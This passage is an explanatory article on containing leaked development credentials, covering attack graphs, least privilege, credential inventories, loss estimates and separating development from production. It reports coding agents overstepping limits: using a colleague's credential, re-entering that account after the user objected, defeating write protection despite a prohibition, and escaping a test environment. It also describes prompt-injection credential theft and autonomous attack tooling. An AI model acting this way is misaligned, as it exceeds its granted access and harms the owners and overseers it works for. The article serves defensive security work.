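# Limiting what a leaked development credential can open

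## What makes a development credential a partial or a complete path

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a computer system that its holder may do something. Software developers need many of them, such as one to fetch the company's code, another to start a rented server and another to look inside a database. Many teams now also give credentials to AI coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read files, run commands and send network requests on somebody's behalf. Some of these credentials leak, and people or agents use others in ways nobody intended. Limiting what a leaked credential can open is the part of security engineering that assumes a leak has happened and tries to contain the damage. It aims to prevent a stranger or a misguided agent with one development key from reaching the live service or the customers' data.

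A leaked key that opens nothing valuable by itself can still do harm if its holder gets a second key or a colleague's approval, or finds a flaw in some program.

### Scope and reach

A request for data must pass two checks, authentication and authorization. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authentication as verifying who makes a request, and authorization as granting that person or program access to certain information. A credential is used for authentication, and a list of permissions governs authorization. Many keys are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds a copy, from anywhere. The tutorial compares protected information to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of them.

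Production means the live systems and data that customers depend on. Programmers mostly work elsewhere, on laptops, test servers and test databases, where a mistake takes an afternoon to fix. A development secret is a credential that a team issues for this work and that a developer or agent can see while doing it. The name describes only the credential's purpose, so a key created for development may also open production, and you can't tell by looking at it.

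Engineers distinguish a credential's scope from its reach. Scope is the set of actions and resources the credential is allowed to use, which an administrator can read on a settings page. Reach is everything a holder can read, change or obtain by starting from that credential, including through other credentials found along the way. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difference by asking whether a man called O'Hara could get at file X. Checking whether he has permission for X is only the first step. One must also check whether he may change the permissions on X, then whether he may change the list of people who may change them, and so on up.

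### An exploit path, step by step

A development credential is a complete path if it alone is enough for its holder to reach something valuable. For example, an online bookshop's agent might be able to see two keys, a cloud key that can read the customer database and a key that opens only a test database of invented customers. The cloud key is a complete path because a thief who copies it can get real names and addresses with one request. The test key would give the thief only invented records.

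Most real cases take more than one step, and engineers draw them as a graph of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Each node is something an intruder can hold, and each edge points from it to something else the intruder can then obtain. A chain of edges ending at a valuable asset is an exploit path. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) gives an example in which the nodes are machines, accounts and groups of accounts. Alice logs in to her desktop, so whoever controls the desktop can act as Alice. She belongs to a project group that administers a test machine, so an intruder on the desktop can take over the test machine in three moves. If an administrator removes Alice from the group, one edge disappears and the intruder can no longer reach the test machine.

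Dunagan and colleagues then drew this graph for a real organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. An intruder who took over almost any machine there could go on to take over many others. Nobody had planned this; people had granted extra privileges one at a time, each for a sensible local reason, and had no tool for seeing their combined effect. After the configuration changes that *Heat-ray* picked out, an intruder could reach a large part of the network from 96% fewer machines. This result comes from a single organisation, as few are willing to share data that shows how to break into them. The method has since spread, and *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes attack-graph analysis as standard practice in enterprise security. Lambert, of Microsoft, writes in *Changing the physics of cyber defense* that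 a graph lets defenders ask directly whether someone can get from identity A to infrastructure B. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* makes the underlying complaint that companies keep inventories of their assets, while intruders move along the connections between them.

In Alice's graph, every edge works alone. To show partial paths, a graph must allow one step to have several requirements. In *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019), for example, one exploit works only if a certain configuration is in place and the intruder already holds two separate privileges, while a different exploit gives the same result. The intruder must meet every requirement of a step but needs only one of the alternative steps. *Ontology-based Attack Graph Enrichment* (2022) gives a rule with two requirements for a common case: if an intruder can run code on a machine, and a previous user's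 credentials are still in its memory, the intruder can collect those credentials.

Suppose a programmer at the bookshop once saved a deployment password (the one for putting new code on the live servers) in the test database and forgot to delete it.

| Step | What the holder needs | What the holder gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud key | Customer records |
| 2 | Test key | Everything in the test database |
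| 3 | The test database, with the forgotten password still there | Deployment password |
| 4 | Deployment password and a second engineer's approval | Control of the live shop's code |
| 5 | Control of the live shop's code | Customer records |

The reach of a credential c is a set H that starts with c and whatever any outsider already has. Whenever all of a step's requirements are in H, the step's gain is added to H, until no step adds anything. If the final H contains the customer records, c is a complete path. If it doesn't, c is a partial path when there is some extra thing X such that c and X together reach the records but X without c does not. For the test key, the procedure runs through steps 2 and 3 and stops at step 4, where X is the second engineer's approval. If the forgotten password is deleted, the test key contributes nothing towards reaching the customer records in this small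 table.

Whether a development credential is a partial or a complete path depends on the whole table, and very little on the credential itself. If a manager drops the approval rule to speed up releases, the test key becomes a complete path, even though the key and its scope on the settings page haven't changed.

A partial path keeps its value because an intruder can hold on to the access already gained. Someone stuck at step 4 can keep the deployment password and wait for a careless approver or a newly discovered flaw. Dunagan and colleagues trace the repeated use of identities taken from captured machines back to the first Internet worm. Logical attack graphs assume that an intruder never gives up a privilege once gained. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) calls this assumption monotonicity. It fails when a credential expires or its owner cancels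 it, which is one reason to prefer short-lived credentials.

### Least privilege and separation of privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight principles for designing protection, and most of the practice here follows from two of them. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone investigates a misuse. Separation of privilege means that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. They credit this point to R. Needham in 1973 and give bank safe-deposit boxes as an example. Once different people or programs hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock.

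Least privilege and separation of privilege are easy to confuse, but they change different columns of the table. An administrator who applied least privilege to the cloud key would reduce what it opens, say from the full customer database to a daily count of orders. A thief could still get the counts without anyone's help. Under separation of privilege, the key would keep its full scope but open the database only after a second engineer approved the session, so the stolen key alone would not be enough.

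A team needs to both limit a credential's permissions and require a second credential, because neither measure is always enough. An agent that repairs faulty customer records must be able to change those records, however narrow its other permissions are. A second credential adds no protection if it is stored with the first. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) finds this problem in coding agents that run without asking for approval, where a single session may read secrets, run commands and open network connections. Programs that the agent starts also inherit cloud keys from its environment variables (named settings that the operating system passes from one program to the next) unless something removes the keys first. If a bookshop requires two credentials for its customer database but stores both in the agent's workspace, anyone who can read the workspace can get everything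 needed to open the database.

A scientific meeting that Singapore convened in May 2026 produced a consensus report with a stricter version of least privilege for agents. An agent should have only the capabilities that its current task and context require, and these should change as the task changes. When the agent needs more, someone has to authorise the increase explicitly, rather than letting the agent inherit it from broad permissions received at deployment. The report pairs this with isolating the running agent by restricting the files and network addresses it can touch. The difference from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 version is mostly timing. They wrote of "the job", but an agent may go through several jobs in an afternoon, and permissions that cover all of them would give it more access than it needs for each one. The contributors count least privilege among the clearest points of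 emerging agreement between governance frameworks, but they note that it is not yet an enforceable regulation and call their findings exploratory.

### How a development secret gets misused

In the most familiar cases, someone publishes or steals a development credential. A programmer might save a key in a public code repository, or an intruder might copy one from a laptop. GitGuardian, a company whose detectors search for such keys, counted almost 23.8 million in public GitHub commits from 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) repeats this figure but cautions that detection does not show that a key still worked. Agents add new places for copies. Once a secret enters the text that a model reads, according to the paper, duplicates can end up in conversation histories, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages.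 Anyone who finds a long-lived bearer credential in one of those places can use it from elsewhere. Kenney and colleagues work for a company that sells a product to prevent this, though their list of places does not depend on the product. *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents on harmless tasks, includes an example of such copying. During a data migration, all four pairings of agent and model in the example copied production credentials from a settings file into files that they left on disk.

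A second kind of misuse can begin while the key is still in the workspace. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an attack in which the instructions are in a web page or a bug report that the agent reads while working. An agent that can run commands then searches configuration files, login keys and logs for credentials. It can upload what it finds or hide it in a public comment for the attacker to collect. Filters help only somewhat. Kenney and colleagues cite a test of ten defences in which none proved robust.

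Even without an attacker, an agent may meet an obstacle, find a credential that would remove it, and use it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public dataset, cut each one partway, and had a second model play the user and the computer from that point on. The agent had to submit its code for review, its own credential failed, and a named colleague's valid credential was supposed to turn up in a nearby file. Depending on the model, agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. In one run, it reasoned that switching accounts might be risky but switched anyway. After the user objected, it went back into the colleague's account to undo the submission. These rates probably understate the tendency,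 since in some runs the agent never issued a command that would have revealed the credential. Lim and Neo also cite OpenAI's report that its model GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

A written rule can help with this last kind, but a team cannot rely on it to stop every agent. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, agents met a write-protected file and got around the protection in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, two of the three models stopped entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, still did it in 13 sessions.

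### Why every visible credential counts as one that may be used

In all of these cases the database grants access because it checks only whether the key is valid, not why the holder is using it. A low rate of misuse does not help much either. If an agent misuses a colleague's credential in 1% of the situations where it could, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one misuse in 100 such situations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A team with several busy agents could reach 100 such situations quickly.

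GitHub therefore designs on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write what it should not. For credentials, this means asking what the holder of a leaked key could reach and setting aside, at least at first, how likely the leak is. But GitHub concedes that an agent with no secrets is less useful, and coding work needs wide access to tools and files. Dunagan and colleagues faced the same problem with people. Some of the permissions that made Alice's desktop dangerous were ones she might need for her job, so they looked for changes that would not stop anyone from working. A test key that opens only invented records easily meets that standard. The cloud key is harder because some programs need the real customer records, so the team has to decide where that key lives and what else its holder must have.

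## Listing what each credential opens and estimating the loss

Before the bookshop decides where to keep its cloud key, it needs a list of every credential its agent can reach, including those nobody meant to give it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) points out that agents inherit whatever is in the developer's environment, such as a login key or a token for the site that hosts the code. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) gives the same warning about OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw takes on the trust of its machine and of every identity it can use there, so Microsoft recommends running it only where it can reach no credentials but its own, which a team can't confirm without a list.

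### Searching the agent's workspace

The search should run on the agent's machine and under the agent's account, to find what that account can read. According to GitGuardian, credentials are usually found in settings files (often called .env), the folder where Amazon's cloud tools keep their keys, the shell history (a record of the commands typed at the terminal) and the configuration of the agent's own tools. Attackers search the same places. In November 2026 an intruder pushed a key-stealing script into tens of thousands of GitHub repositories, and according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), it collected cloud credential files, shell histories and tokens for AI services.

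Environment variables need a separate check because they may exist only in a running program's memory. GitGuardian describes a flaw in Amazon Q, a coding assistant, that the security company Wiz disclosed in June 2026. The assistant loaded tool settings from any folder a developer opened and, without asking, started whatever program those settings named. That program inherited the developer's live cloud keys. Amazon has since fixed the flaw.

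Tool configuration has become a common place for keys because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a language model to outside services. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 MCP servers, the programs that make these connections. Of these, 88% needed a credential and 53% relied on a fixed key or token. A fixed credential has to be stored somewhere, and setup guides often have users paste it straight into the configuration file.

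Git, which most teams use to store their code, needs the most careful search. It saves each change as a snapshot called a commit, so a key deleted in one commit remains in earlier ones. The search therefore has to cover old commits and side branches as well as the current files.

The list should also record every copy of each credential. Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious program that spread through shared code packages in late 2025, published what it stole, which allowed GitGuardian to count copies. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 33,185 different secrets on the 6,943 infected machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked, and each of these appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Servers that build and test code made up 59% of the machines, so the sample does not represent typical laptops. The malware also did not search agents' memory folders, so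 the number of copies may be higher.

Two precautions keep the inventory from causing a leak. It should never contain the secrets themselves, only a fingerprint of each one (a short code computed from the secret that can't be used to recover a strong key). An ordinary search program should search for the secrets, so that none of them enter the text a model reads.

### Identifying each credential

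The team can do little with a string of random characters until they know who issued it, who owns it, what it may do, when it expires and whether it still works. The first few characters sometimes identify the issuer. But GitGuardian could tie only 55.4% of the secrets it found in 2025 to a particular service. The rest were passwords and private keys that might belong to anything, and somebody has to read the surrounding code to find out what they open.

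Even a recognisable key may not show what it opens. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) explains that Google's keys for its maps and for its Gemini language model start with the same characters. A maps key is supposed to be visible in a web page, while a Gemini key lets its holder run up a bill. Only the issuer's settings page shows which service a key opens.

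Who published a key can be a misleading guide to whether it affects the company. In GitGuardian's example, a cloud key in a programmer's personal repository looks alarming but may belong to the programmer's own account. A key that a stranger published may look irrelevant until someone notices that the code around it mentions one of the company's internal services.

The team can test whether a key works by making a harmless request with it. Amazon's cloud has one that returns only the name of the account and role behind a key. The team should test only credentials it owns.

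For the bookshop, the finished list might begin like this:

| Credential | Found in | Owner | Scope | Expiry | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | Environment variable | Operations team | Read the customer database | None | Customer records |
| Test key | Settings file | Programmers | Read the test database | None | Invented records, deployment password |
| Deployment password | Test database | Unknown | Put new code on the live servers, after approval | None | The live shop's code, with a second engineer's approval |
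| Model key | Tool configuration | One programmer | Send requests to a paid language model | None | The shop's account with the model's provider |

The deployment password was not in the agent's workspace at all. It is on the list because somebody followed the test key.

### Following what it opens

Filling in the last column takes the most work. For each credential, the team signs in with it and checks what data it can read, which other identities it can act as, which stores of secrets it can open and what it can change. The team adds a row for each new credential it finds and checks it the same way, stopping when a full pass through the list adds no new credentials. This is the procedure from the previous section for computing the set H.

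Malware takes much the same steps. In May 2026 Microsoft described a malicious package whose code collected Amazon cloud keys, looked up whose they were, tried to take on further roles, and then read the secret stores in more than 16 of Amazon's regions. An inventory that records only which account a key belongs to misses the further roles and secrets the key can open.

Some chains run through several companies' products. SecuritySenses describes one that starts with a leaked credential for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. That credential can expose the passwords for a store of packaged software, which can then open the store's private packages and the private code behind them. GitGuardian's detectors found nearly 2,000 new leaks of this kind on GitHub in the first quarter of 2026, and 28% of the credentials worked when they leaked.

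Write access can matter more than read access. In the November campaign against GitHub repositories, the intruder used 4,837 stolen accounts to open test requests in 61,764 repositories. About one in six belonged to someone other than the account's owner, usually a colleague or employer who had given the owner write access. A token's row should therefore cover every project its owner can write to, not just the one the agent is working on. Help Net Security reports that the script also created new long-lived Amazon keys and rewrote the rules on who could use a role. If a credential can create other credentials or change permissions, its row should include all the access it could grant.

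ARTEX, an open-source program that tests a company's defences by attacking them, automates this kind of search. A user called Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. An operator types in a goal, and language-model agents work towards it in a loop. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* describes the steps. A planning agent reads a graph of everything found so far and assigns short tasks. Worker agents carry them out with real tools and add each discovery to the graph, which starts the planner again. The loop ends when the agents reach the goal, but the bookshop's inventory has to continue until nothing new turns up, because it must cover every goal an intruder might have.

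### What the tools miss

Software can do part of this work. GitGuardian's ggshield, an open-source program that runs on the developer's machine, searches for secrets and, according to GitGuardian, recognises more than 400 types. GitGuardian's paid products also show each credential's owner, risk score and permissions.

Other tools use a cloud provider's permission settings to work out what each credential can reach. They draw the same kind of graph as *Heat-ray*, with an arrow from one program to another if the first may act as the second, create a key for it or change its permissions. BloodHound does this for Microsoft's directories and cloud, and PMapper does it for Amazon's cloud accounts.

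Such a map would show that the bookshop's test key can read the test database, but not that a programmer left the deployment password in one of the rows, which is the only reason the test key matters. Permission settings list who may open a store, but not what people have put in it. They also cover only one provider's cloud, so the map would not show what a password for an outside payment company opens.

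Search tools have different gaps. GitGuardian calculates that a team that deals only with keys confirmed as working would miss 46% of the secrets it rates critical, because no automatic test exists for an ordinary password or private key. The same survey found that about 28% of incidents occurred only outside code, in places such as chat messages and support tickets. An agent with access to the team's chat can read any secrets posted there.

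The inventory needs a row for access that involves no visible secret, even though a search for secrets won't find it. In July 2026, researchers at Noma Labs posted a bug report containing instructions for an agent that GitHub runs inside projects. The agent used permission it already had to fetch a file from a private repository and publish its contents in a comment, without revealing a key.

### How often keys leak and how long they last

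GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, which it reports as a 34% rise from 2024. It measures that rise from about 21 million secrets in 2024, lower than the 23.8 million reported earlier, so the two published totals aren't directly comparable. The number of commits grew faster, by 43% over the year, so each commit was slightly less likely to contain a secret.

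The survey also found that commits listing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author had a leak rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool, since a developer decides what to publish and can override its warnings. The gap is also rough because, from April, the agent's commits were about twice as long as other people's, which left more room for a key. The monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%, and fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, level with human programmers. The yearly average of 3.2% is above that peak, so the two figures can't come from the same calculation. The data do support the conclusion that the difference had disappeared by the end of 2025.

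Tool configuration is a source of leaks. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked. The true share may be higher, because this figure includes only keys that passed an automatic test.

The more troubling problem is that leaked keys often keep working for years. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. Truffle Security, which also sells secret-detection software, searched an August 2025 copy of 224 million public repositories. In July 2026 it tested each suspected credential against its issuer and found 543,699 that worked. Half of these had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009.

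This count is probably low for the repositories it covers, because the copy held only the current version of each project's main branch, not its history. Truffle Security also reports 11.62 working keys per million files last changed in 2025, up from 3.72 for files last changed in 2014. Some of that increase would appear even if programmers had leaked keys at a steady rate, since owners have had eleven more years to cancel the older ones. GitHub has blocked uploads of recognised keys by default since February 2024. Truffle Security says this roughly halves leaks of those types, but 51.8% of the working credentials it found were of types the default setting doesn't block.

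None of these surveys gives the chance that a particular key will leak in a given year, because they count only the keys that leaked. They also show that old keys still work, but not how many have been misused.

### How quickly an intruder can use one

An exposed key does no harm until somebody finds it, which used to take a specialised scanner or patience. GitGuardian tested whether an attacking agent needs either. Its researchers built a simulated GitHub repository and planted nine credentials in the configuration files, old commits and side branches. They had a version of ARTEX with no secret scanner examine it. Some prompts told the agent to look for secrets, and others asked only for an assessment of the repository's security.

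In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt hadn't mentioned credentials, and it used only everyday search commands. One of the keys it recovered was an Amazon key that the researchers had deleted in the next commit. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a sponsored article by GitGuardian, reports that the model then declined to use what it had found. The test therefore measures only discovery, on one artificial repository built by a company that sells protection against leaked credentials. It does show that an intruder can search old commits with little effort, so the bookshop's own search should include them.

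On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that intruders were using ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, the passwords that programs use to sign in to a company's systems. In one intrusion, an agent found a program's secret and used it to sign in to the owner's Microsoft cloud as that program. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys.

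A batch of the agent's requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, and about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one. GitGuardian's article says that no human helped. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) says more cautiously that Microsoft presents such corrections as signs of how the agents behave. It also stresses that five minutes is a single observed case, not an average. Accounts also differ on the software. GitGuardian's article places the intrusion in the ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360 says that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general.

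The application secret was enough to open the vault, and the vault held further credentials, so after the five minutes the intruder could start the same search again with those. How far such an intruder gets depends on the application's permissions, which its owner sets. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that from 28 October a single internet address was signing in to other organisations' systems with leaked application credentials that were still valid. In one case the intruders also took data from storage accounts and used the victim's AI services.

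Other intrusions took longer. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, names six groups that have used the program. One of them, Storm-0940, went from choosing its target to holding privileged access in less than three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). At the security company Barracuda, an intruder started from an unused cloud key and took over about ten cloud accounts before somebody noticed after 44 hours, according to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. Cancelling leaked keys once a week would be too slow to stop even the slowest of these intrusions.

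### Putting a figure on the loss

A long inventory raises the question of what to fix first. One way to answer it is to estimate what each credential costs the team in an average year:

Expected yearly loss = chance that the credential leaks in a year × chance that its holder then reaches the asset × value of the asset

The team estimates the loss for every pair of a credential and an asset, and adds up the results. A credential "leaks" when somebody who might misuse it gets hold of it. An asset's value is what its owner would lose, including fines and departing customers.

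In this invented example, the bookshop's cloud key has a 0.2 chance of leaking in a year, and losing the customer records would cost $10 million. The key opens the database directly, so a thief who has it succeeds with a chance of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the chance that the thief makes a mistake or somebody stops the theft in time. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.9 × $10 million, or $1.8 million a year.

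The bookshop then changes the design so that the key alone no longer opens the database. A thief must also find a second credential (chance 0.3), get into the private network where the database accepts connections (0.5) and persuade an engineer to approve the session (0.2). If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03. The expected loss falls to $60,000.

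That figure depends on the second credential being stored apart from the cloud key. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a programmer saved both in the same file. The chance that the first step succeeds is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, the chance that the whole path succeeds is 0.065, and the estimated loss more than doubles to $130,000. The "Found in" column of the inventory would show that the two credentials share a file, but the settings page would not.

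If an intruder makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 0.03 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The expected loss then goes back up to about $0.9 million, half of what it was before the bookshop did any work.

Independence matters here too, but this time it helps the thief. If the 0.03 means that the path is open at 3% of companies and always shut at the rest, trying 20 times doesn't raise the chance of success, and the estimated loss stays at $60,000. On the other hand, a thief who gets past one step usually keeps that access, and with seven tries at each step the three chances rise to about 0.92, 0.99 and 0.79. The chance of getting past all three is then 0.72, and the estimated loss is $1.4 million.

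| Invented design | Chance of reaching the asset | Value of the asset | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key opens the customer database | 0.9 | $10 million | $1.8 million |
| Three independent steps, one attempt | 0.03 | $10 million | $60,000 |
| Same steps, second credential perhaps in the same file | 0.065 | $10 million | $130,000 |
| Same steps, 20 independent attempts | 0.46 | $10 million | $0.9 million |
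| Same steps, seven tries at each, gains kept | 0.72 | $10 million | $1.4 million |
| Key opens only daily order counts | 0.9 | $50,000 | $9,000 |

The leak chance is the least reliable number in this estimate, and the surveys can't provide it. It matters little when a team compares two designs for the same key. Moving from a direct path to three steps cuts the estimated loss by a factor of 30 whether the leak chance is 0.2 or 0.02. The dollar figures work well for ranking the rows of the inventory but much less well for setting a budget.

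Adding up the estimated losses for each credential can overstate or understate the total. If two keys open the same database, the sum counts the customer records twice, although a thief gains little by stealing them again. Understating the loss is more dangerous. Two credentials may each give partial access with a small estimated loss but together open everything, and adding their separate losses misses this. The remedy is to treat credentials that would leak together, such as all those in one workspace, as a single item, and to search from the start for what they open in combination.

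### Removing authority compared with adding steps

In the last row of the table, the bookshop has limited the key to a daily count of orders. A thief with this key still succeeds nine times in ten, but the loss cannot exceed 0.2 × $50,000, or $10,000 a year, however many attempts anyone makes. The ceiling for the three-step design is still $2 million because its path still leads to the full customer database.

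Removing authority from a credential usually helps more than adding a step that an intruder is unlikely to get past. It is also easier to verify. A team can test whether the key can read the customer table in a few minutes, but an estimate that an intruder has a 0.2 chance of talking an engineer into an approval is a guess about people and about tools that may be better next year.

The best argument for extra steps is that each failed attempt leaves a trace, and present-day attacking agents leave many. Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed sign-ins in one operation against Microsoft 365 accounts, at up to 2,900 a minute. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it warns that later ones may be stealthier. If the bookshop's staff notice the third failure and cancel the key, the intruder never gets the other 17 attempts. But this works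 only when someone is watching and can act within minutes, and the half a million working keys in public code suggest that many owners aren't watching or can't act that quickly. It also fails when the intruder already has a valid credential, since a successful sign-in with a stolen key looks like normal use by a program.

The team cannot remove access to real addresses from every credential, because the program that sends out parcels needs them. For that program's credential, the team must rely on extra requirements, and should prefer ones that an intruder cannot get past by luck, such as a key that works only from a particular machine. The bookshop's agent writes and tests code, so it does not need real addresses.

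### What the holder stands to gain

The loss formula measures what the owner loses, not whether anyone will attempt a theft. A thief who cares only about money will try when the chance of success times the proceeds is greater than the cost of trying.

To continue the invented example, suppose that the customer records would sell for $100,000. At a 0.03 chance of success, an attempt is worth $3,000 to the thief. It isn't worth making if it takes a skilled person a week and costs $5,000 in wages, but it is worth making many times over if an agent can do it for $50. Extra steps that would have deterred a human thief may not deter an automated one, so the estimate of 20 attempts may be too low. The order counts might fetch only $20, so even at a 0.9 chance an attempt is worth $18, which is less than the agent's $50 cost.

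Limiting what a key opens deters thieves less than it seems to, because a thief can't see what a key opens without signing in. Signing in once takes almost no effort, so automated tools try whatever keys they find. A smaller payoff mainly reduces the effort a thief makes after that first sign-in. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, watched one group use ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days and confirmed further activity inside nine of them. A confirmed success rate below 5% didn't make the campaign pointless, because the other targets had taken so little effort. A human operator still steered the agents at the main decisions.

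Thieves sometimes avoid paying the $50 by using stolen keys for AI models. Amazon's cloud division ran decoy servers that imitated language-model services and captured requests from attacking agents between 3 October and 5 November. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that the most significant ARTEX campaign the division saw used stolen model keys to fund the search for more keys. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81% in a year. The bookshop's model key opens no customer data, but it still belongs in the loss estimate, with the account's spending limit as the value of the asset. A low limit reduces the loss and makes the key less useful for the next attack.

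An agent uses a credential to make progress on its task, so the resale price of customer records doesn't affect what it does. In November 2026 the software company WorkOS confirmed that an agent had broken into one of its internal sales applications and taken customer data. A researcher had been using ARTEX to run a security benchmark, and the agent had escaped from its isolated test environment. The researcher did not intend the intrusion and deleted the data.

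For such an agent, a credential is useful if it removes the obstacle in the way. The colleague's credential in Lim and Neo's experiment was tempting because it could be used to submit the code. If it had only allowed reading code, an agent might still have tried it, but the attempt would have failed and left the colleague's account unchanged. A refusal may not stop the agent, because trying again takes little effort and the next file may contain another credential. The bookshop therefore has to check whether each credential within the agent's reach could let it finish a task in a way it shouldn't, including credentials that no thief would pay for.

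## Separating development from production

Both of the bookshop's keys connect development, where people write software, to production, where customers use it. The cloud key does this directly, and the test key does it through the forgotten deployment password. An environment is a set of servers, databases and accounts that a team runs for one purpose. Separating two environments means removing the connections between them, so that a thief who takes everything in the bookshop's development environment gets nothing that works in production.

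### Credentials that production does not recognise

The payment company Stripe, for example, gives each shop one set of keys for test mode and another for live payments. With a test key, the bookshop's agent can charge made-up card numbers and check that the checkout page works without moving any money. Someone who steals the key can create more fake sales, but can't refund a real order or look up a real customer.

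Using a test key is safer than narrowing a live key's permissions, because an administrator can widen those permissions again by mistake, but no setting turns a test key into a live one. The team still has to make sure developers use the test key. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro searched settings files that a coding agent had left in public repositories. The secrets it found included a production token for Square, a payment company that also offers test credentials.

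A team can do the same for its own services by giving the test shop separate passwords and a separate list of users. This takes deliberate effort, since the quickest way to build a test server is to copy the live one, including its keys.

### Three degrees of separation

How firmly production rejects a development credential depends on what the two environments still share.

| What the team separates | What a leaked development secret can still do | One mistake that joins the environments again | Cost of running it |
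|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets, within one cloud account | Whatever its permissions allow, anywhere in the account | A permission that is too broad | Almost nothing |
| Cloud accounts or projects, under one organisation | Whatever its permissions allow in the development account | A production role that trusts the development account | Duplicate servers and settings |
| Identity systems, with separate signing keys | Whatever its permissions allow in development, perhaps including creating users there | An application from development that production accepts | Two user accounts for each employee |

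If development and production have different secrets but share an account, only permission rules keep a development key out of production, and many keys have almost no restrictions. The security newsletter tl;dr sec cites research on 64,024 leaked Amazon keys, of which 84% had full administrator access. A key with that access opens the live database as easily as the test one, even if it was meant only for development. Leaked keys come disproportionately from careless owners, so the share with administrator access is probably lower at a well-run company. Even so, the bookshop shouldn't assume its development keys have narrow permissions.

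If development and production have separate accounts in Amazon's cloud, even an administrator of the development account has no access to the production account unless somebody in production grants it. The exception is the account that manages the whole organisation, which can usually enter the others, so nobody should do development work there.

Cloud companies generally charge for what runs inside an account, not for the account itself, so most of the expense and work of a separate development account comes from running a second copy of everything and keeping the two sets of settings alike. A local imitation of the cloud can reduce both. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes a free program that imitates Amazon's services on a developer's own machine. Agents wrote tests, corrected them until they passed against the real cloud, and then built an imitation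 that passed the same tests. Goldberg doesn't discuss credentials, but code that runs against an imitation should not need a real cloud key. The early version had gaps, and a team would still need a real development account for whatever the imitation gets wrong.

Separate identity systems go further. When a person or program signs in, the identity system issues a token, which is a short message stating who the holder is. It signs the token with a private key, and other services check the signature with the matching public key. Production accepts a message m with signature s only if

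Verify(production's public key, m, s) = true.

The development system can sign tokens only with its own private key, and production's signature check rejects those tokens. An intruder who took over the whole development identity system could create an administrator with any name, but still couldn't make a token that production accepts. If both systems shared a signing key, the signature would pass. Production would then depend on further checks, such as whether the token names the right service, and a programmer can forget to write those.

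With a second user directory for development, somebody has to close two accounts when an employee leaves, and the development account is easier to forget. A small company would probably get most of the benefit from separate cloud accounts, which cost little and stay isolated until somebody in production explicitly connects them.

### Microsoft's forgotten test application

Microsoft had an arrangement close to the strongest of these, but intruders still got past it. The company detected them in its corporate systems on 12 January 2024. Microsoft (2024) identified the group as Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

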